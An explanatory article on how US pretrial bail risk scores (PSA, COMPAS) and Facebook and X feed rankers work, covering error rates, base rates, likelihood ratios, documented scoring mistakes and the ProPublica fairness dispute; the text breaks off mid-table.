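# AI in bail decisions and news feeds, and what its failures cost

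## How courts use bail scores and how platforms rank feeds

Courts in the United States use statistical tools to help decide who may leave jail while a criminal case is pending. These tools produce a bail score, a number or category that estimates the risk that a defendant released before trial will miss court or be arrested again. Social media companies use predictive software called feed rankers to choose and order the posts each user sees. Both kinds of software use records of past behaviour to estimate what a particular person is likely to do next. A judge decides what to do with a bail score, whereas a feed ranker acts on its estimates directly.

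### From arrest to the judge's first decision

The process from arrest to release varies by state. California documents its process in detail because its legislature requires a yearly account. The Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, describes each step in its *Report to the Legislature* (2026).

Suppose police in one of the state's 58 counties arrest a man for stealing a car. The officer could release him on the spot with a citation for certain minor offences, but for this one takes him to the county jail, where staff book him, recording who he is and the accusation against him. The sheriff then checks whether county rules allow his release on a citation. The rules typically depend on the seriousness of the charge, his criminal history and any earlier failure to appear (missing a required court date). If he qualifies, he signs a promise to come to court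 and goes home without seeing a judge.

If he does not qualify, he can still pay to leave. Bail is money or property pledged to guarantee his return to court, and a county schedule lists an amount for each offence. Most people who post bail go through a commercial bond company, which typically charges 10 percent of the amount and generally keeps the fee even if prosecutors never file charges. On bail of $20,000, he would pay the company $2,000. If he cannot pay, he waits in jail to see a judge.

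During this wait, pretrial services staff, usually in the county probation department, run facts from his record through a risk tool to produce a score. Thirty-seven counties use or are moving to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors and requires no interview. The score goes into a report for the judge, along with material such as his criminal history and a summary of the officer's grounds for the arrest.

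California law generally requires a first hearing within 48 hours of arrest, excluding Sundays and holidays. Thirty-five of the state's courts have procedures for deciding on release earlier. In 19 of them, the report goes to the court automatically when it is finished, so a judge can review it outside working hours. Nationally, the research firm Policy Research Associates (2023) put the hearing at about 8 to 48 hours after booking, and said it is more often before a magistrate than a judge.

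The judge has four main options:

- Release on recognizance. The man goes home on a promise to return and pays nothing. He must usually stay in the area and keep away from any victim.
- Release with further conditions, such as regular check-ins, drug testing or a GPS tracker.
- Cash bail. Since a 2021 ruling by the state's supreme court, *In re Humphrey*, the judge must consider what he can afford.
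- Detention, if he poses a significant risk to public safety or is unlikely to come back.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) itself recommends neither release nor detention, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which supports courts that use the tool. Local officials write a separate table that matches scores to suggested levels of supervision. A judge can depart from the suggestion, which is called an override. Utah uses the PSA statewide, and the Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* states that judges need not follow it.

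Many people leave jail before a judge sees their risk score. Between July 2024 and June 2025, California's courts outside Los Angeles reported about 281,000 releases of people whose cases were still open. Roughly three quarters were citations from jail or releases on posted bail. Judicial officers who had a risk report released the rest, on recognizance or with monitoring. Judges use the reports in somewhat more cases than that quarter, since they may also read one and then set bail or order detention. Agencies produced 191,381 reports in the same year. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) puts the number of defendants assessed nationwide at over one million a year.

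### From publication to a place in the feed

Facebook's software determines where a published post appears in each user's feed. Suppose a woman posts photographs of her new bakery, and a friend opens the app that evening. Her post is one of many he could see, and most users have more posts available than they could browse in one session. Meta, which owns Facebook, has published an account of how the software ranks them.

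The software first gathers new posts from the man's friends, Pages he follows and groups he has joined, leaving out any that Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. For each post, it then collects signals, which are pieces of recorded information. Meta uses thousands of them. Some describe the post, such as whether it contains a photograph and how many comments it has. Others describe the man's history with the woman's posts, or his device, including its battery level.

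Meta uses more than 100 models to predict from signals how likely a user is to click on a post, comment on it, share it, linger over its photographs or hide it. It also surveys users on whether particular posts were worth their time, and uses the answers to predict whether the user would say this post was. Other models estimate whether the post is problematic and should reach fewer people.

The software combines the predictions into a relevance score and sorts the posts by it, adjusting the order somewhat so that he does not get a run of posts from the same group. Then it adds recommended posts and advertisements. The bakery might come second on his screen and fortieth on another friend's, because each user gets a separate set of predictions. The software uses whatever he does next, whether he comments or scrolls past, in later rankings.

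Most of these predictions concern engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes ranking by predicted engagement as the backbone of social media platforms. The company decides how much a predicted comment counts relative to a predicted click.

Other platforms leave more of the ordering to a single learned model. xAI (2026), the company behind the social network X, released code in which a transformer ranks everything in the main feed. A transformer is the type of neural network that underlies chatbots, and this one derives from xAI's chatbot model, Grok. The trade publication PPC Land reported that the transformer replaced a system that relied partly on hand-written rules.

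Meta says more than 2 billion people have a personalised Facebook feed. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press report, put the average for all its apps together at 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026. That figure includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use mainly for private messages, so it overstates the audience for ranked feeds.

### Advice and automatic action

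Most bail scores come from fairly old-fashioned statistics, although people call them AI, as they do the systems that rank feeds. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk tools in criminal justice and concluded that most use classical statistical models. COMPAS, a commercial tool prominent in debates about fairness, appears to work much like a weighted sum. One possible reason is that the tools use few inputs (age, criminal history, pending charges and the like), so a more complex model would find little extra.

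A simple score is easier to dispute. The PSA's factors and points are public and fixed, so a defence lawyer can recalculate the score and challenge a wrong entry. Nobody could check a Facebook ranking this way, because it uses thousands of signals and Meta notes that its systems change frequently as they learn.

The larger difference is who acts. A judge reads the bail score together with the facts of the case, may hear from both sides, and then decides. That leaves room for information the tool has no field for. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness and machine learning, describes an automated system without such room. It assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver, and the assessment included a question about foot problems. An assessor recorded no foot problems for one person, because that person was an amputee. But Dyevre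 and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge may also respond to fatigue, or to a defendant's manner, which may indicate very little about risk.

A feed ranker works without a judge or anyone else reviewing each ordering before the user sees it. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, which describes how Facebook suggests posts from outside a user's connections, states that the software "automatically determines" what appears and in what order. Employees choose what the models predict and how to combine the results, and users can hide a post afterwards or switch to a tab that shows the newest posts first. Bail scores and feed rankers therefore differ in task scope, meaning how many people a system affects, how many kinds of action it takes, how far it acts without a human check, and for how long.

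### Errors and targets

For both systems, the seriousness of a given number of mistakes depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the predicted outcome is. If 200 of 1,000 released defendants are arrested again before their cases end, the base rate is 20 percent. The rate is much lower for narrower outcomes. Pollanen gives 20 to 30 percent for any new arrest, but 2 to 5 percent for arrest on a violent felony charge. A low base rate can make a useless tool look accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that if fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 percent of the time.

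A risk model typically produces a probability, while a court needs categories such as "high risk". A threshold separates these categories. Suppose the court sets it at a 30 percent chance of a new arrest, and 250 of the 1,000 defendants score above it. Of these, 100 are arrested again. The other 150 are false positives, people the tool flagged who would not be arrested again. Another 100 people score below the threshold but are arrested again, and these are false negatives.

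If the court raises the threshold to 50 percent, only 80 defendants score above it, and 45 of them are arrested again. False positives drop from 150 to 35, while false negatives rise from 100 to 155. With the same tool, the court has spared some people unnecessary restrictions but missed more of those who go on to be arrested again. Statistics can't settle whether that is an improvement, because it depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

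Feeds involve the same choice. Meta removes or demotes posts that its software predicts are objectionable. Demoting a nurse's photograph of a healing wound as graphic violence is a false positive, and leaving a gory video's rank unchanged is a false negative.

All these counts rest on the assumption that the system predicts the right thing. Often it predicts a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for what its owners care about. Courts care about crime, but nobody has a complete record of crime, so bail tools predict arrests. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* calls this a "target of convenience". Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police may be selective about whom they arrest for the crimes they do see. A defendant who commits an unsolved burglary therefore counts as a success, while one whom police arrest by mistake counts as a failure. Missed court dates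 have a similar weakness, because the record can look the same for a defendant who fled the state and one who had no ride to the courthouse.

Feed rankers usually use engagement as their proxy target. A user who spends ten minutes in a furious comment thread and regrets it may produce much the same data as one who spends ten minutes enjoying a conversation. Meta says it combines many predictions because no single one measures value perfectly. This helps when the predictions have different flaws, but less when they share one, and predicted clicks, comments and viewing time could all be high for the furious user. Engagement may also suit the owners, since a company that sells advertising gains from time spent on its apps. In that case, the objection would be to the company's goal, and better measurement would not resolve it.

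### What to find out about either system

Anyone judging a bail score or a feed ranker needs to answer five questions in order, because the later answers are hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

1. What the system aims at. This means the exact quantity it predicts or maximises, set against what the court or company wants. A low error rate in predicting arrests is weak evidence about crime if arrests are a poor record of crime.
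2. How often it errs. False positives and false negatives need separate counts, at the threshold actually in use and with the base rate beside them.
3. Who bears the errors. A false positive in court falls on the defendant, and a false negative may fall on a later victim. In a feed the cost may fall on the reader, or on an author whose post hardly anyone sees. The same total can also fall mostly on one group of people.
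4. What changes when the system is in use. An accurate score has little effect if judges routinely disregard it. Finding out takes a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, such as judges deciding without the score or users seeing a differently ordered feed.
5. How bad a failure can get. An average error rate gives little idea of the worst case, which also depends on how many people a fault reaches and how long it runs before somebody notices and can stop it.

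## Building a bail score and reading a high-risk label

To build a bail score, researchers study defendants whom courts released in the past and find which facts in their records tended to go with a missed court date or a new arrest. Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp built the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) this way between 2011 and 2013, under contract to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures. According to a factsheet by students and researchers at Stanford Law School (2019), they had 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, dating from 2001 to 2011. They used only about 750,000, leaving out incomplete records and defendants who had not left jail at any point before trial, since those defendants had no chance to miss court or commit a crime outside.

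### Choosing what to predict

The PSA predicts three outcomes separately, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* defines each one. A missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or a similar order, so the count depends partly on how readily local judges issue warrants. A new criminal arrest is any arrest during release, including a citation without a trip to jail. A new violent criminal arrest is any such arrest for a violent offence.

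Testing a tool against arrest records cannot show how far the last two outcomes depart from actual crime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that police rearrest 200 of 1,000 released defendants. Of these, 30 had done nothing, while 150 of the other 800 committed a crime that police never traced to them. The builders' records would then show 200 failures and 800 successes, and 180 of those labels would be wrong. A tool that reproduced the records perfectly would still have a measured error rate of zero. Collecting more arrest records would not reveal the real numbers. If police watch some groups more closely than others, the wrong labels will also be unevenly distributed among them.

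Builders could wait for a firmer sign of guilt than an arrest, such as a formal charge. A dispute in San Francisco shows how much this choice can change the results. SF Pretrial, a nonprofit that supervises released defendants there, had a "safety rate" of 94 percent for 2025, the share of clients who did not appear in court on a new charge or a probation or parole violation. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026), court staff counted new arrests instead and got 69.5 percent.

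The definition probably does not explain the whole gap. The court did not know when each client's supervision had ended, so it assumed supervision lasted until the case closed and may have counted some arrests made after supervision ended. It was also explaining why it wanted to move the work to another agency. But many arrests never lead to a charge, so a count of arrests will normally show more failures than a count of charges. Charges are also an imperfect measure of crime because they leave out offences that prosecutors could not prove.

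### Inputs and points

VanNostrand and Lowenkamp had hundreds of possible inputs, including employment, housing, drug use and mental health, and many came from interviews with defendants. They found that interview answers did not improve the predictions, so they kept nine factors that staff can take from records. This makes the tool cheap to run and avoids scoring people on whether they have a job. But the score cannot respond to most changes in a person's life. A defendant who has stopped drinking and found work since his last conviction gets the same score as if he had done neither.

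They set the points with logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each fact multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other facts stay the same. They then rounded these multipliers. Lowenkamp said the rounding made scoring easier and was meant to help the tool work in more places.

The points in the score measure how strongly a fact predicts a later arrest, so the results can look odd. In KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates*, a local television report, the former San Francisco police chief Tony Ribera objected that ten violent offences add no more to the score than three. The report also pointed out that a felony earns no more points than a misdemeanour. Both descriptions are broadly right. A felony is more serious than a misdemeanour but may not be a better predictor.

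Consider again the man arrested for stealing a car. Suppose he is 21, has a shoplifting charge pending, has one earlier misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the full point tables, which produce these results for him:

| Factor | His answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
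|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge pending at arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court date in past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Older missed court date | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
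| Total points | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

A dash means the factor does not affect that outcome. For missed court dates and violent arrests, a conviction of either kind adds the same single point.

The pending shoplifting charge adds three points to his new-arrest score, more than any other item. It counts in full even if prosecutors drop it a month later. The PSA therefore uses arrests both as the outcome it predicts and, through pending charges, as an input.

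### Cutting the scale into categories

The PSA converts the points into scores from 1 to 6 for missed court dates and for new arrests. For violence, it converts them into a flag, which appears at four points or more. The factsheet gives the share of defendants in the original data who had each outcome:

| Score | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.3% |
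| 2 | 15% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 23% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 31% | 30% | 4.3% (flag) |
| 5 | 35% | 48% | 6.1% (flag) |
| 6 | 40% | 55% | 11.1% (flag) |

The steps between scores are uneven. Going from 4 to 5 on the new-arrest scale adds 18 percentage points, while going from 1 to 2 adds five. The pattern may vary from place to place. Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) found roughly even steps for new arrests and weak evidence of uneven steps for missed court dates.

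The violence flag loses more information. Defendants just below the cutoff were arrested for violent crimes at a rate of 3.9 percent and those just above it at 4.3 percent, yet a judge sees "no" for the first group and "yes" for the second. The judge also sees "yes" for defendants in the top group, whose risk was more than twice that of the lowest flagged group.

Builders have little guidance on where to set the cutoffs between risk levels. *What Is Risk Assessment*, from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, acknowledges this and advises agencies to consider local conditions, including how many people they have the resources to manage. This is sensible for planning, but it means a "high risk" label can partly reflect an agency's resources. The same defendant could be labeled high risk in a well-funded county and moderate risk in a poor one.

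### Turning scores into advice

New Jersey uses the PSA statewide, with its own rules for turning scores into a recommendation. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), staff first check the charges, then look up the two scores in a grid. A 4 for missed court dates and a 5 for new arrests lead to the third monitoring level. The man would go home, with one phone call and one face-to-face meeting every other week.

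Small changes in his record would alter this advice considerably:

- If prosecutors had dropped the shoplifting charge before his arrest, his new-arrest score would be 3, and the advice would be a monthly phone call.
- If he were 23, his new-arrest score would be 4, and he would have one call and one meeting a month.
- If he had served a qualifying jail sentence, two more points would take his new-arrest score to 6. The framework would then recommend against release, as long as his charge was serious enough for detention to be lawful.
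- If police had also charged him with carrying a handgun without a permit, his scores would stay the same, but the framework would raise the advice by one level, to home detention or electronic monitoring.

The last change comes from policy rules that override the score, and the PSA's design creates a need for them. A defendant with no convictions and no pending charge can get at most three violence points, even if the current charge is violent and he is 20 or younger. The violence flag requires four, so he cannot receive it. The New Jersey Attorney General's *AG letter asking for bail reform changes* listed gun cases that had received low scores. In one, police accused a man of pointing a handgun at his stepdaughter's boyfriend. He scored 2 and 3, with no violence flag, and staff recommended release. New Jersey Courts (2022) put into effect a later state law that requires staff to recommend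 against release for certain gun charges, whatever the score.

The PSA's supporters disagree with part of New Jersey's approach. In *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research advises that local grids never recommend detention or money bail. Its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that the law determines who is eligible for detention, so the grid should apply only after a judge has decided to release the defendant.

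The wording of a recommendation matters too. For the riskiest defendants, New Jersey's early reports recommended no release or, failing that, release on strict conditions. In one appeal, the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2017) explained that no release was the preferred option. The trial judge, who did not have the memorandum that later clarified this, had already released the defendant.

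A risk estimate also does not show what would reduce the risk. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes defendants whom cash bail would keep from a new arrest, those who would be arrested with or without it, and those whom it would make more likely to be arrested. All three could have the same score. The evidence on monitoring suggests that this matters in practice. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* cites research in which court reminders improved attendance by roughly 30 to 50 percent, but studies of monitoring have generally not found fewer new arrests. The man's fortnightly meetings may help him get to court, but they probably won't do much about the outcome on which he scored highest.

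### COMPAS and its private formula

Outsiders cannot recalculate a score from COMPAS, the commercial tool. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes what the tool's maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), has disclosed. COMPAS collects 137 items through a questionnaire. Some concern criminal history, and others are more personal, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage. The tool groups the items into subscales and combines these with the person's current age and age at first arrest. The published violence formula names its five components but replaces every weight with the letter "w".

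Northpointe then converts the raw total into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population. The same answers could therefore produce a 6 in one county and an 8 in another.

Rudin and her colleagues tried to check the formula against scores from Broward County, Florida. The documentation implied that each extra year of age lowers the raw score by a constant amount. They looked at people with no criminal history beyond their current arrest, whose scores should have depended almost entirely on age, and found that the scores did not fall in a straight line as age increased. In their reconstruction, a year of age lowers the violence score about eight times as much for a 20-year-old as for a 50-year-old. Younger people are arrested more often, so this design may well be sensible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. The reconstruction also depends on assumptions that the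 researchers could not test.

Letting a company keep its formula secret gives it a reason to invest in building one. But Rudin and her colleagues cite several studies in which simple models, using age and counts of past crimes, predicted as well as more complex ones, which weakens this argument for secrecy.

### What AUC measures

Researchers usually summarise how well a risk tool predicts with the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. For a tool that predicts rearrest, the curve plots the share of rearrested defendants the tool flags against the share of other defendants it flags, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who was not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

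Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a systematic review that found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. At 0.64, if one person has the predicted outcome and another doesn't, the tool ranks them in the right order 64 times out of 100. Another review, of nine sentencing tools, found values from 0.42 to 0.82, or 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. An older analysis of 68 studies found averages of 0.66 for general offending and 0.72 for violent offending. The tools clearly do better than chance, but they often rank people wrongly.

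An AUC doesn't measure how often a high-risk label is right. It compares people who are arrested again with people who aren't, one pair at a time, so it stays the same whether new arrests are common or rare. But if only 3 in 100 defendants would be arrested for a violent crime, even a small error rate among the other 97 produces many wrong flags. Pollanen estimates that if an outcome has a 50 percent base rate, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 would be right about 70 percent of the time when it flags someone. With a 3 percent base rate, the estimate falls to about 10 percent.

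AUC also averages over every threshold, including many that no court would use. A court that uses one threshold needs to know how the tool performs there.

### How often a high-risk flag is right

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome. Suppose 30 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested for a violent felony if released. A tool flags 12 of those 30 people (40 percent) and 97 of the other 970 (10 percent). Its positive predictive value is 12 out of 109, or 11 percent.

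The general formula follows from the same steps. Call the base rate b, the share of true cases flagged s, and the share of everyone else flagged q. Among N defendants:

Correct flags = N × b × s

Wrong flags = N × (1 − b) × q

Positive predictive value = bs / (bs + (1 − b)q)

Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones makes the relationship easier to see:

Correct flags / wrong flags = [b / (1 − b)] × [s / q]

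The first bracket is the odds of the outcome before anyone runs the tool. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the tool flags people who will have the outcome than people who will not. A flag multiplies the odds by this ratio. In the example, multiplying odds of 30 to 970 by a ratio of 4 gives 120 to 970, or 12 to 97.

Turning the formula round gives the strength a tool needs. For a flag to be right with probability a, the likelihood ratio must be at least:

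[a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − b) / b]

If a flag is right half the time, the first bracket equals 1, so at a 3 percent base rate the tool needs a likelihood ratio of 970/30, or about 32. Pollanen calls this barrier the "likelihood ratio wall" and estimates that current tools have ratios of roughly 2 to 6. The table shows the required ratio at different base rates, and what a tool with a ratio of 4 would achieve.

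| Base rate | Ratio needed to be right half the time | Share of flags that are right, at a ratio of 4 | Flagged people per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 57% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 9 | 31% | 3.3 |
| 5% | 19 | 17% | 5.8 |
| 3% | 32 | 11% | 9.1 |
| 2% | 49 | 8% | 13.3 |

Pollanen calls the last column the "number needed to detain". At the 3 percent base rate, a court that jailed everyone flagged would jail about nine people to prevent one violent offence. This assumes that jail prevents the offence and that arrests for violence are a fair measure of violent offences.

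The estimate of 2 to 6 is less certain than the formula, which is ordinary probability. Pollanen calculated a ratio directly only for COMPAS, getting 4.3 from data on 4,743 people in Broward County, and otherwise inferred low values from published AUCs. The Broward data used a broad definition of violence, with a base rate of 17.3 percent, and a tool might separate people better or worse under a narrower definition.

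The PSA's original data provide a separate check that doesn't require estimating the ratio. Even among people with the top violence score, only 11.1 percent had a new violent arrest. The share for everyone with a flag must be lower, because the flag also covers groups with rates of 4.3 and 6.1 percent. So there is strong evidence that most violence flags are wrong, in the sense that no violent arrest follows.

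One objection is that these base rates come from released defendants. Judges may have kept the most dangerous people in jail, in which case violence would be more common if courts released everyone. Pollanen answers that even if the base rate doubled to 6 percent, the required ratio would still be about 16.

The law also doesn't set 50 percent as the test for detention. Pollanen agrees and uses it only as a familiar comparison. Federal law is stricter, requiring "clear and convincing" evidence that a defendant is too dangerous to release. Federal judges in one survey put that standard at about 75 percent on average. With a 3 percent base rate, reaching it would take a likelihood ratio of 97.

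A flag that is usually wrong can still be informative. In the example, 18 of the 891 people without a flag, or 2 percent, are later arrested for a violent crime. Flagged people are more than five times as likely to be. Their 11 percent risk might justify a weekly phone call, since an unnecessary call does little harm. It is a much weaker reason to hold someone in jail, because eight of every nine flagged people would not be arrested for a violent crime if released.

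A judge who picks out dangerous defendants by instinct also needs a likelihood ratio of 32 to be right half the time, and dropping the tool does not make the judge's instinct that accurate.

### Why recalibration does not help

A court could try to repair a misleading score by recalibrating it. A score is calibrated when its predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. If a tool gives a group of people a 40 percent risk and only 11 percent of them have the outcome, its makers can rescale the score to report 11 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that few studies of risk tools report calibration, so it is often worth checking.

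Rescaling leaves everyone in the same order, however. The same 109 people score above the rescaled threshold, including 12 true cases and 97 others. The tool still flags the same share of true cases and the same share of others, so the likelihood ratio cannot change. Some methods also merge neighbouring scores, which removes a few possible thresholds but adds no better ones.

Moving the threshold, by contrast, changes who gets a flag. A court could raise it until only four of the 1,000 defendants were flagged. If two of them were true cases, the flag would be right half the time but would miss 28 of the 30 people it was meant to find. Avoiding this trade-off would require information that separates the two groups better. Pollanen doubts that criminal records contain it and opposes collecting more intrusive data to look for it.

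Reporting the actual odds could still change what judges do. Pollanen proposes printing a warning beside each violence flag that it is right about one time in nine. *Responsible Use*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, recommends reporting the likelihood of success, which here would be an 89 percent chance of no violent arrest. A judge might react quite differently to that than to "high risk of violence", though both could describe the same person.

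### Common outcomes are easier

A flag is more likely to be right when the outcome is common. With a 25 percent base rate, which is typical for any new arrest, a likelihood ratio of 3 is enough for a flag to be right half the time. This is consistent with the PSA's original data, in which about 48 percent of people with a new-arrest score of 5 had a new arrest, as did 55 percent of those with a 6.

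A high-risk label is more accurate when it predicts "any new arrest" partly because that outcome is broader. It includes a citation for a minor offence as well as an armed robbery, and a judge deciding whether to jail someone presumably cares far more about the robbery. Accuracy figures for new arrests therefore lend little support to a decision based on fear of violence. Courts need figures for the outcome they are worried about, at the threshold they use.

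### Wrong answers and how people found them

All these figures depend on staff entering the facts correctly. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Readiness* explains that in most places staff look up the nine PSA factors in local databases. The questions are simple, but answering them often means interpreting complicated records. For example, a worksheet from San Luis Obispo County (2021) defines a prior sentence to incarceration as 14 days or more in jail or prison, not counting suspended sentences, so staff must work out from a criminal record what sentence a court imposed and whether it suspended any part.

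A mistake on this question became public in San Francisco in 2017. Police arrested 19-year-old Lamonte Mims on 4 July for having a gun while on probation. A week later a judge released him with regular check-ins, in line with the PSA-based recommendation. On 16 July someone shot and killed photographer Edward French at a viewpoint in the city. Prosecutors charged Mims and another suspect with murder, and both pleaded not guilty.

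The head of the nonprofit that prepared the scores then admitted to NPR, in WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder* (2017), that someone on her staff had miscalculated the days Mims had spent in jail. According to ABC7 News, he had served three months in neighbouring San Mateo County, so the answer about prior incarceration should have been yes. KTVU reported that the two missing points would have changed the recommendation from release with conditions to no release. The same kind of change would turn the car-theft defendant's 5 into a 6.

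The judge might have released Mims anyway, since the advice was not binding. But his criminal record was in the court's papers, so anyone in the room could have recalculated the score and noticed the error. Apparently nobody did until after the killing. KTVU quoted a transcript in which the prosecutor said the assessment seemed to take account of everything in Mims's file.

One case doesn't show how common such errors are. A spokesman for the district attorney said at the time that the calculations had been wrong "on many occasions", but gave no number. More recently, the San Francisco sheriff's office checked 22 assessments and judged them 98 percent accurate. The court objected that the sample was only 0.27 percent of the 8,134 assessments SF Pretrial completed in 2025.

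The 98 percent figure is also hard to interpret. A single faulty assessment among 22 would lower the rate to about 95 percent, so the office was presumably counting individual answers. If it checked nine answers on each form, 98 percent would mean about four wrong answers out of 198, which could have affected up to four of the 22 people.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research requires courts to calculate scores by computer, print all nine answers in the report and continually check the quality of scoring. Automatic calculation prevents addition errors, but it cannot correct a wrong answer that someone typed in. Software that reads the records itself can also fail. Imai and colleagues found that Utah's system could not score people whose out-of-state records it could not read. Leaving them unscored is at least safer than treating an unreadable record as a clean one.

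Errors in COMPAS are harder to prove because its formula is secret, as Glenn Rodríguez found when he applied for parole in New York. A secret formula would create the same obstacle for someone challenging a bail score. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that the parole board turned him down in 2016, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction, but an evaluator had answered yes to question 19 on his form, which asks whether the person appears "to have notable disciplinary issues".

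Rodríguez could see the mistake but could not show that it mattered, because the weights were secret. He compared his results with those of other prisoners and found one whose answers matched his except on that question. Then staff reassessed another prisoner, changing only that answer from yes to no, and that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1.

The official responsible for Rodríguez's assessment agreed in writing that his answer should change, but nobody rescored him. He returned to the parole board with the same high score in January 2017. According to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), he eventually won parole and left prison that May.

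Errors can also make a person look safer, and that person has no reason to complain. Rudin and her colleagues found many people in the Broward County data with long criminal histories and low COMPAS scores. Some of these scores may come from data-entry errors, and others may be what the formula gives for correct data. The researchers could not tell them apart without knowing the formula's weights.

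## Checking whether a bail score's errors fall unequally

A risk flag can be right about equally often for Black and white defendants, yet wrongly mark a far larger share of Black defendants who don't reoffend than of white defendants who don't. COMPAS, the commercial tool with the private formula, did this in Broward County, Florida. People have argued since 2016 about whether that makes it biased.

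In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter and dropped them when a woman ran after her. She had a juvenile record of misdemeanours, and COMPAS rated her risk 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted tools worth $86. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS rated his risk 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

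### ProPublica's count

The journalists checked thousands of cases because two can't show a pattern. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained scores for 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong.

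A new arrest within two years counted as reoffending, but traffic tickets and arrests for missing court did not. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and the journalists treated a medium or high score as a flag. After they dropped people with too little follow-up, 7,214 remained, including 6,150 who were Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
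| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool flagged. It was 45 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool did not flag. It was 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants. When the journalists used a stricter cutoff, counting only scores of 8 to 10 as a flag, a gap remained, with false positive rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants.

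### The maker's reply

Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, looked instead at the defendants who were flagged. Among them, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again. This share is called the positive predictive value, and researchers use the term "predictive parity" when it is equal across groups.

Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp (one of the PSA's two builders) defended COMPAS with a related test, calibration across groups. This test checks whether people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate, whatever their race. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that the test applies to the score itself, independently of any decision a court bases on it. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova found that COMPAS approximately passes both tests in the Broward data.

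The score is less well calibrated by sex. ProPublica found that 61 percent of men rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 48 percent of women. A judge who reads a woman's high score the same way as a man's will overestimate her risk. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Problems in ProPublica's analysis

Most researchers who used ProPublica's data, including Northpointe's, missed a mistake in them. ProPublica said in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that one of its main models included only people with two years of records. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the two-year dataset also included people with less than two years of records if they had a new arrest. Someone scored in November 2014, 17 months before the records ended, was included only if they were arrested again.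 The mistake added 998 people, all with new arrests.

| | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
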